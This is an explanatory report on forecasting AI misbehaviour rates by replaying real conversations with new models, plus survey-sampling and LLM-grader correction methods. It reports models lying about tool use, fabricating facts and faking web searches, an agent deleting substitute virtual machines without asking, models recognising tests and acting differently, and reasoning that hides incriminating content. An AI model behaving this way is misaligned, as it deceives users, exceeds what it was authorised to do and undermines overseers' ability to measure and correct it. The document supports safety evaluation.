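Deployment simulation replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply of its own.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. Another model then grades every reply against fixed instructions for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast.
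5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

Every message has the same chance of entering the test, so selection does not bias the forecast for that traffic, as long as the model replies in the simulation as it would in use. The result is a failure rate per reply. The share of users who will meet a failure also depends on how many messages they send and what those messages are about.

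The comparison in step 5 checks the sampling and the simulation but not the graders. If a grader misses half of the model's lies, the forecast and the measured real rate will both be half the true figure, so they will still agree. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders also rely on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before replying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. The measured rate could therefore fall from one model to the next even if behaviour stays the same.

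### Predicting which problems would grow

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, eleven of which were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task.

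The predictions for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because those for earlier models were retrospective. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

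In five cases the simulation was right and the Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concern extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism test prompts, so the Challenging Prompts could not predict a change in either direction. It is fair to count this as a failure, since a test that never finds a problem doesn't help a developer. But the simulation's success on extremism rests on very few events. GPT-5.1's extremism rate of 2 per 100,000 means about four replies in a sample of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

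The simulation was right on eight of the 14 smaller changes and the Challenging Prompts on nine, so neither did much better than random guessing. Many of those changes were too small to matter or to distinguish from chance.

The simulation made one large error, on sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the real rate rose by about two-thirds. Results on the Challenging Prompts also wrongly suggested a fall.

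The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says in its opening list of key points that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. The article later explains that this figure applies only to large changes, but it doesn't mention that there were 13 of them or that the method failed its main statistical test.

### The forecast that nothing would change

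That test compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation did not beat that forecast (one-sided *p* = 0.66). If neither method had any advantage, chance alone would give the simulation a result at least this good about two-thirds of the time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change also had a median error of about 1.5. It did well on the nine of 20 rates that had changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

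The two methods differed on particular behaviours:

| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

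The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. A developer who saw the forecast beforehand would have had a reason to delay the release.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

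The choice of score also affected the result. The researchers used the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the real results would be to someone who believed the forecast. For a forecast rate $p$ and a real rate $\theta$, the score per reply is

$$-\big[\theta\log p+(1-\theta)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. This gives more weight to common behaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it cost the simulation more ground against the no-change forecast than the 21-fold error did, because fabricated facts were nine times as common as calculator hacking. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight. Among the other nine, it was closer for three.

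Such a comparison can be sensitive to an ordinary copying mistake. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the inputs raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The simulation did better in the comparison with Challenging Prompts. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its test result. The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they found and fixed a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the real rates. A line fitted to only three points is also a weak baseline.

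Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated audit of simulated conversations, run afterwards, showed that this method would also have found the behaviour before the model's release. Nobody had written a test for it, and searching the old model's conversations would not have revealed it because it was new. However, this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so it is limited evidence that an audit would find the next new behaviour.

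### Imperfect simulation or changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. They then had three rates to compare:

- GPT-5.4 replying in the simulation to GPT-5.2's users, which is the forecast
- GPT-5.4 replying in the simulation to its own users
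- GPT-5.4's real replies to its own users

The first two rates differ only in the prompts. The last two use the same kind of prompts, so a gap between them comes from the simulation. If the three rates were 10, 12 and 24, the change in prompts would account for a factor of 1.2 and the simulation for a factor of 2. The errors can also cancel. With rates of 20, 10 and 20, the forecast would look perfect even though the change in prompts and the simulation each introduced an error of a factor of 2.

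The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since replaced it. They were surprised that changes in the prompts over these few months mattered less than the simulation, since this kind of dataset shift had caused so much trouble for hospital software.

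Prompts still changed enough over time to affect the results. The typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but now think the most recent weeks would have been a better choice.

OpenAI still uses the method, but its record of checked forecasts has not grown as fast. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It did rerun GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic and found a median error of 1.5 from the simulation alone. Some of that error was due to chance, but several of the gaps were probably too large to be.

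### Agents that use tools

Simulation is hardest for agents, which may read files, run commands and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Testers often can't recreate the state of every system the agents touched, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees gave to Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results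 and read-only access to network services.

A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a little better at telling the simulated version from the real one. When it both wrote the new replies and judged them, it picked the simulated version as real 42% of the time.

Real use has given some support to the forecasts for coding agents. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it substituted three others without asking. In a simulation with more than 54,000 employee tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

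All of these tasks came from people who work at an AI company. OpenAI treats the results as a sign of risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

### Prompts that look like tests

Handwritten and synthetic prompts are also weak because models can often recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests in each of six groups of traditional tests covering coding, mathematics and misbehaviour. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The usual giveaways were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

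A model that recognises a test when asked may not have thought about it while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised every transcript from SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, as a test, but its reasoning on those tasks never mentioned a test of its alignment. Its reasoning did mention such a test in 26.8% of runs on tests of *scheming*, which check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

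A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, because it expects someone to check. It may also behave worse. Researchers at OpenAI point out that a model can realise it is in a test and wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction.

Their study of o3, an earlier model, found no constant relation between misbehaviour and *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In a test where a high score would count against the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between a late stage of training and release, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had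 stopped thinking about oversight in the second test or had only stopped writing it down.

Evaluation awareness is a different problem from a skewed case mix. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its measured rate will be about 0.5%. In traffic where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate will be about 1.9%. Reweighting the prompts can't fix this, because the measured rate for each kind of prompt is wrong.

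The problem may grow as models improve. During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though that stage included no alignment tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, adds that some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Training meant to make a model safer can therefore make its test results harder to interpret.

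But selected prompts don't have to look like tests. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests of this kind don't have this problem. Ivanov, an independent researcher, reports building scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use. A developer can avoid evaluation awareness and still get a failure rate hundreds of times higher than the rate in real traffic.

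The low average rate of suspecting a test in simulated traffic could also hide a high rate in the few conversations where a model could do serious harm. If these made up one conversation in 1,000, and the model suspected a test in all of them, the overall rate would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point. For a safety claim, the rate in these conversations matters more than an average taken mostly over ordinary requests, such as homework help and recipes.

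### Whose conversations are in the sample

Deployment simulation samples uniformly, but only from the conversations left after several exclusions. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which people can use for conversations they don't want kept, and all traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers using the API. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file.

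Some of these exclusions probably make the forecasts too low. People may well turn off data sharing or open a Temporary Chat when the subject is sensitive, and disallowed content is more likely to come up in those conversations. Leaving out conversations with attachments also removes cases where a model misreports what a document contains. Excluding enterprise traffic might instead make the forecasts too high, if that traffic is mostly routine office work.

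The check after release cannot reveal any of this, because the real rates come from the same filtered traffic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies in the included traffic and 200 of every 100,000 in the excluded traffic, which makes up 40% of the total. A forecast of 100 would match the measured rate, but the rate over all traffic would be 140. The researchers say that their figures best represent the filtered traffic. The figures may not apply to the users of a product that a company builds on the API.

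Tests on real traffic also use past users to represent future ones. When a company first lets its chatbot send email, earlier conversations can't show how the chatbot will use that ability. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a large change in model capabilities, since the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to each other.

Even with the same users, the earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's replies. If the new model is more flattering or more evasive, real conversations with it will go differently, and a test of a single reply will miss that. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. But a single reply gives little evidence of something like emotional reliance, which can build up over weeks, and the forecast for that category was too low by a factor of three. The researchers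 do not attribute the error to testing single replies, and with 20 categories some errors of that size are to be expected.

No sample of ordinary size will contain failures that occur once in ten million conversations, so OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

### WildChat and the problem of access

People outside the company cannot run the same test because they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its creators collected a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

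Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old and written by people who knew strangers would read them. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check a company's claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

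The average combines very different results for different behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. For the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat contains few long agent tasks, and reweighting its conversations can't add more.

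Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

Unlike private traffic, WildChat can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

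This agreement supports using provoking prompts to compare models, even though the failure rates they produce are a poor guide to ordinary use. It does not show that everyday conversations can measure the risk of serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, which both methods would detect. The judge was also an OpenAI model scoring related models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed their ranking.

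Only OpenAI could calculate the 2.44, because measuring the error requires the real rates. An auditor who ran the WildChat test on another company's model would not know how wrong the result was. The error might well be larger, since WildChat's conversations came from people using OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections of conversations against their private traffic and publish the results. Outsiders could then judge how far to trust the public data without seeing anyone's private messages, but auditors would still have to trust the company to report the comparison accurately.

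## Sampling designs and corrections that support a deployment error rate

An organisation with access to its own stream of real cases can estimate a deployment error rate, with a margin of error, instead of guessing how far a selected test is from everyday use. It can do this through *probability sampling*, which gives each case a known chance of selection. The steps are to state the claim and the target population, find a sampling frame that covers that population, draw the cases, record every exclusion, label the cases with the correct answers, estimate the rate and check it in use.

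### From a claim to a sample

Suppose a clinic wants to claim that its chatbot will err on fewer than 5% of the questions patients send it next year. The claim specifies a population, a period and a limit, but the clinic also has to decide what counts as an error before anyone sees the results. Next year's questions don't exist yet, so the clinic samples from this year's and assumes that next year's will be similar, an assumption it can only test later.

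The sampling frame is the clinic's log of questions. If the log is missing 10% of them, perhaps because the software discards messages in some languages, even a perfect sample describes only the other 90%. If the error rate on logged questions is 3.8%, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 3.4% to 13.4%.

Software should draw the sample with random numbers, because people who pick cases "at random" by hand tend to skip the ones that look tedious or odd. The tester then records every drawn case that drops out. If experts cannot settle the right answer to 60 of 1,000 sampled questions, and the chatbot errs on 30 of the other 940, reporting an error rate of 3.2% assumes that it erred equally often on the 60. The true rate in the sample could be as low as 3.0%, if it erred on none of them, or as high as 9.0%, if it erred on all of them. A tester who quietly replaced the 60 with clearer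 questions would also report about 3.2%, and readers wouldn't know about this range.

### Consecutive, random and stratified samples

A consecutive sample, like consecutive enrolment in clinical studies, takes every case in a period and doesn't need a complete list in advance, but it represents only that period. A *simple random sample* from the whole year's log avoids this problem by giving every question the same chance of selection.

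For a simple random sample of $n$ cases with error rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the report's usual example, 90% of deployment cases are routine (2% error) and 10% are complex (20% error), so a sample of 1,000 cases gives an expected estimate of 3.8% with a standard error of 0.60 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to just under 5.0%, which would barely support the clinic's claim.

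That formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 1,000 questions come from 50 patients who sent 20 each, questions from the same patient will resemble each other and add less information. If errors on the same patient's questions have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the standard error rises from 0.60 to 0.84 points. In experiments on surgical video, Reinke and colleagues found that ignoring such grouping can understate uncertainty and change the ranking of algorithms.

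In a *stratified* sample, the tester divides the frame into strata and draws a random sample from each. Taking 900 routine and 100 complex cases keeps the deployment proportions and lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.58 points, because the number of complex cases no longer varies by chance. The bigger advantage is that the tester can deliberately use different proportions and correct for them afterwards.

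### Two ways to undo unequal selection

Let $W_h$ be the share of stratum $h$ in deployment, $n_h$ the number of cases sampled from it and $\hat e_h$ the error rate among them. The reweighted estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat e=\sum_h W_h\,\hat e_h,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat e_h(1-\hat e_h)}{n_h}}.$$

With 500 routine and 500 complex cases, the unweighted error rate is 11%. Reweighting the two strata to their deployment shares gives 3.8%, with a standard error of 0.59 points. Once reweighted, the half-and-half test that looked misleading at the start of the report is about as precise as a simple random sample of the same size, provided the tester drew the cases at random within each stratum and knows the deployment shares.

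*Inverse-probability weighting* does the same job case by case. Each sampled case counts as one divided by its chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of cases in the frame. If the frame has 90,000 routine cases and 10,000 complex ones, each of the 500 sampled routine cases stands for 180 cases and each sampled complex case stands for 20. The test should find about 10 routine errors and 100 complex ones, which gives (10 × 180 + 100 × 20)/100,000 = 3.8%.

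Weighting by case is more flexible, because the chance of selection can depend on anything known beforehand, such as how unsure the system was. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine it with strata. They divide a deployed classifier's cases into groups, sample likely errors more often within each group, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier erred about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about the same precision as 900 random ones. The gains were usually much smaller. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by the classifier's scores without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, probably because the scores predicted errors poorly. With strata, it was 65% more efficient than random sampling.

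Very small selection probabilities can make an estimated error rate unstable, even when they are known. In a frame of 100,000 cases, a case with a 1-in-20,000 chance of selection represents 20,000 cases. If the system errs on that case, the estimate rises by 20 percentage points. A tester can avoid this by setting a minimum selection probability for every case.

Both formulas fail if some kind of case had no chance of being selected. If an audit covers only a chatbot's low-confidence answers, its high-confidence mistakes have a selection probability of zero, and the formulas can't correct for their absence because they divide by that probability. The test without emergencies, described in the discussion of missing groups, had the same defect.

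Reweighting a test that somebody else assembled also assumes that the cases chosen within each stratum are like those left out. If the 500 complex cases were the most difficult in the archive, with an error rate of 30% instead of 20%, the reweighted estimate would be 4.8%. Random selection within strata makes this assumption safe, but if the cases were chosen another way, the tester has to argue for it.

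### Dividing a labelling budget

Expert labels are usually the main cost, so the tester wants to spend a fixed number of them where they reduce the standard error most. The rule for this is *Neyman allocation*:

$$n_h=n\times\frac{W_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_k W_k\,\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}.$$

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its results vary a lot. Results vary little when the error rate is near zero, so each routine case gives the tester less information than each complex one. The number of labels is proportional to $W\sigma$, the stratum's share of cases times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, $W\sigma$ is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 for routine cases and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for complex ones, so out of 1,000 labels, 759 go to routine cases and 241 to complex ones.

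| Design, 1,000 labels | Routine / complex | Unweighted error rate | Reweighted | Standard error | 95% margin for complex cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 / 100 | 3.8% | – | 0.60 | about ±8 |
| Proportional strata | 900 / 100 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.58 | ±8 |
| Equal split | 500 / 500 | 11% | 3.8% | 0.59 | ±3.5 |
| Neyman | 759 / 241 | 6.3% | 3.8% | 0.52 | ±5 |

The best split estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 1,330 randomly chosen labels would, a useful but modest saving. A tester who also has to report on complex cases might still prefer the equal split, which measures those cases more precisely and the overall rate only slightly less precisely.

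The formula requires the error rates that the test is meant to estimate. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring and sample in proportion to stratum size instead. But rough guesses work well enough, at least when the strata are this simple. If the tester guessed that the system errs on 10% of complex cases instead of 20%, the split would be 808/192 and the standard error 0.53. A small pilot or last year's results should provide adequate guesses. Testers should avoid taking very few cases from a stratum with many errors, because with only 20 complex cases the standard error would be 0.98.

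A design that finds failures quickly may not be the best one for estimating a rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing cases for 17 models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty was effective for finding failures early, but using the model's internal representation of the code was more reliable for estimating accuracy. Performance varied a lot between tasks and models, so a method that worked on one system may not be the most efficient on another.

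### When the assumed case mix is wrong

Reweighting corrects for the mix of test cases, but the estimate will be biased if the assumed shares are wrong. If the clinic believes that 5% of its questions are complex when 10% are, the reweighted estimate will be 2.9% instead of 3.8%. If it believes that 20% are, the estimate will be 5.6%, and it will wrongly drop its claim of staying below 5%. Each percentage point of error in the share changes the estimate by 0.18 points. An error of about three points in the share therefore shifts the estimate by as much as one standard error, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this shift.

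A simple random sample of deployment cases doesn't have this weakness, because it reflects the deployment mix. It is therefore safer when nobody knows the mix, though less efficient.

Another remedy is to measure the mix of routine and complex questions separately. Sorting a question into one of these groups usually takes much less work than establishing the right answer. If staff sort 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the estimated share of complex ones will have a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and the standard error of the overall error rate under the best design will rise only from 0.52 to 0.55 points. The staff must define "complex" the same way the testers did.

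With separate error rates for each stratum, the clinic can also update its estimate without new labels. If complex questions rise to 15% of all questions next year, the expected error rate becomes 4.7%, and if they reach about 17%, the chatbot would exceed the clinic's limit. These projections assume that the error rate within each stratum stays the same.

### Why a huge opt-in dataset can lose to a small random sample

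Companies often have far more data from volunteers than they could label themselves. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a month and users rate 100,000 of them. Users rate 1.5% of the wrong replies but only 0.98% of the correct ones, because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. If the true error rate is 3.8%, the rate estimated from these ratings will be 5.7%, even if every rating is accurate.

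Meng's identity shows how little those 100,000 ratings are worth. The squared error of the opt-in average is $\rho^2\sigma^2(1-f)/f$, and the expected squared error of a simple random sample is about $\sigma^2/n$. Setting them equal gives the size of the random sample that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Here $f$ and the correlation $\rho$ between being rated and being wrong are both 0.01, so the 100,000 ratings estimate the error rate about as accurately as labels on 100 randomly chosen replies would. A clinic or company would get a much more accurate estimate by labelling 1,000 random replies.

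With self-selected ratings, the error grows with the population. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which cancels the effect of population size, but self-selection does not. If the chatbot wrote 100 million replies, 100,000 ratings with the same correlation of 0.01 would give an error of 6.0 points instead of 1.9. Meng calls this the law of large populations. For a given correlation, the error in an opt-in dataset depends on the fraction of the population it covers, not the number of records.

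Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the US show the effect on real data. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys from 2021 with official counts of first doses. One, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In April its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by May it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, was far more accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

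The Facebook survey invited people at random, but only from active Facebook users, and it could count only those who answered. Its organisers reweighted the answers by age and sex but not by education, which left people without a degree underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Better weights might not have been enough, since a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round weighted by education and race and still overstated uptake by 14 points in May. Reweighting corrects only for differences between the groups it uses, so people who answer can still differ from people of the same age, race and education who don't.

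### Auditing what the system did not flag

Many organisations pay people to review the cases an automatic monitor flags. Adding a random audit of unflagged cases makes the reviewed cases a stratified sample, and the Begg and Greenes correction is then ordinary reweighting with two strata.

Neyman allocation, which divides labels between groups to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, can assign most labels to conversations that a monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of conversations, and 30% of those are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the unflagged ones. The overall rate is then 0.8%, and the monitor misses about a quarter of the harmful conversations. With 1,000 labels, the best split is 173 flagged conversations and 827 unflagged ones, because there are 49 times as many unflagged conversations. This design estimates the overall rate about as precisely as labeling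 2,800 conversations chosen at random.

The auditors would still expect to find only one or two harmful conversations among the 827. The estimate is unbiased, but the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few events. Very rare failures need other methods.

### Correcting automated grades with a few expert ones

Language models can now grade thousands of answers cheaply, but a biased grader gives a biased error rate however many answers it marks. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of expert grades to measure the grader's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

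$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{automated grades, many cases}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)}_{\text{grader's average error, few cases}}$$

Here $f$ is the automated grade and $Y$ the expert one, both 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where the two variances are those of the grader's mistakes and of its grades. If the grader agrees closely with experts, the first variance is small and the interval is narrow.

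Suppose a grader marks 6.0% of 20,000 randomly drawn answers as wrong. Experts and the grader both check another 500. The grader finds 31 errors among them (6.2%), and the experts find 20 (4.0%). The grader overstates the error rate by 2.2 points in this sample, and subtracting that from 6.0% gives a corrected estimate of 3.8%.

The grader got there by wrongly marking 13 good answers as errors and missing 2 real ones. With those figures the margin is ±1.5 points, hardly better than the ±1.7 from the 500 expert grades alone. A later version, PPI++, does better by giving the automated grades a weight $\lambda$:

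$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader. The best weight here is about 0.56, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.9% ± 1.2 points. With this weight, the 500 expert grades give an estimate as precise as about 980 would without the grader.

The number of human labels an automated grader saves depends on how well its grades correlate with the experts'. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive that, when two systems are compared and automated grades are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automated score differences. They checked the approach on six machine translation datasets. The same algebra applies to a single error rate, so the correlation of 0.71 in the example saves about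 half the labels.

Agreement rates can overstate how useful a grader is. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on which of two chatbot answers was better in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If both options won equally often and there were no ties, that would mean a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of only 13% in human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a grader is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

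High agreement between a grader and people does not justify skipping the correction and running statistics on the grader's raw scores, though researchers commonly do this. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly raw grades can mislead. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and other language models graded them. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were:

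| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction shared between the models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, corrected for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that seemed to rule out the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the same formula that recovered the January pneumonia rate from the share of patients flagged. Sharing one correction across both models assumes that the grader judges them equally well, which was false here. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

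PPI++ put the correct model ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and the interval still missed the true value. On mathematics questions, where the grader was better and the models nearly tied, PPI++ estimated a difference close to zero, while the raw grades again showed a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's quality separately for each model and making a weaker claim when that quality is poor. A correction can remove a mediocre grader's bias, but a grader that can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones adds little.

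Graders can also be better at some kinds of judgement than others. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The grader's *kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 overall but 0.70 on whether an answer had applied medical evidence properly. The expert-graded cases therefore need the same mix of judgements as the rest, or each kind of judgement needs its own correction.

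Expert grades remain necessary, but a research team can collect them once and reuse them. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) developed and tested an automated grader using 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to clinical answers. A hospital that adopts such a grader would still need some expert grades of its own, since its cases and AI system will differ from those in the study.

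Basic prediction-powered inference requires the expert-graded cases and the other cases to come from the same distribution. It estimates the error rate for that distribution, so it doesn't correct for how the cases were selected. Applied to 20,000 cases that are half routine and half complex, it would remove the grader's bias and give an error rate of 11%. The tester would still have to apply it to each stratum and reweight the results to get the deployment error rate of 3.8%.

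### Benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy and deployment

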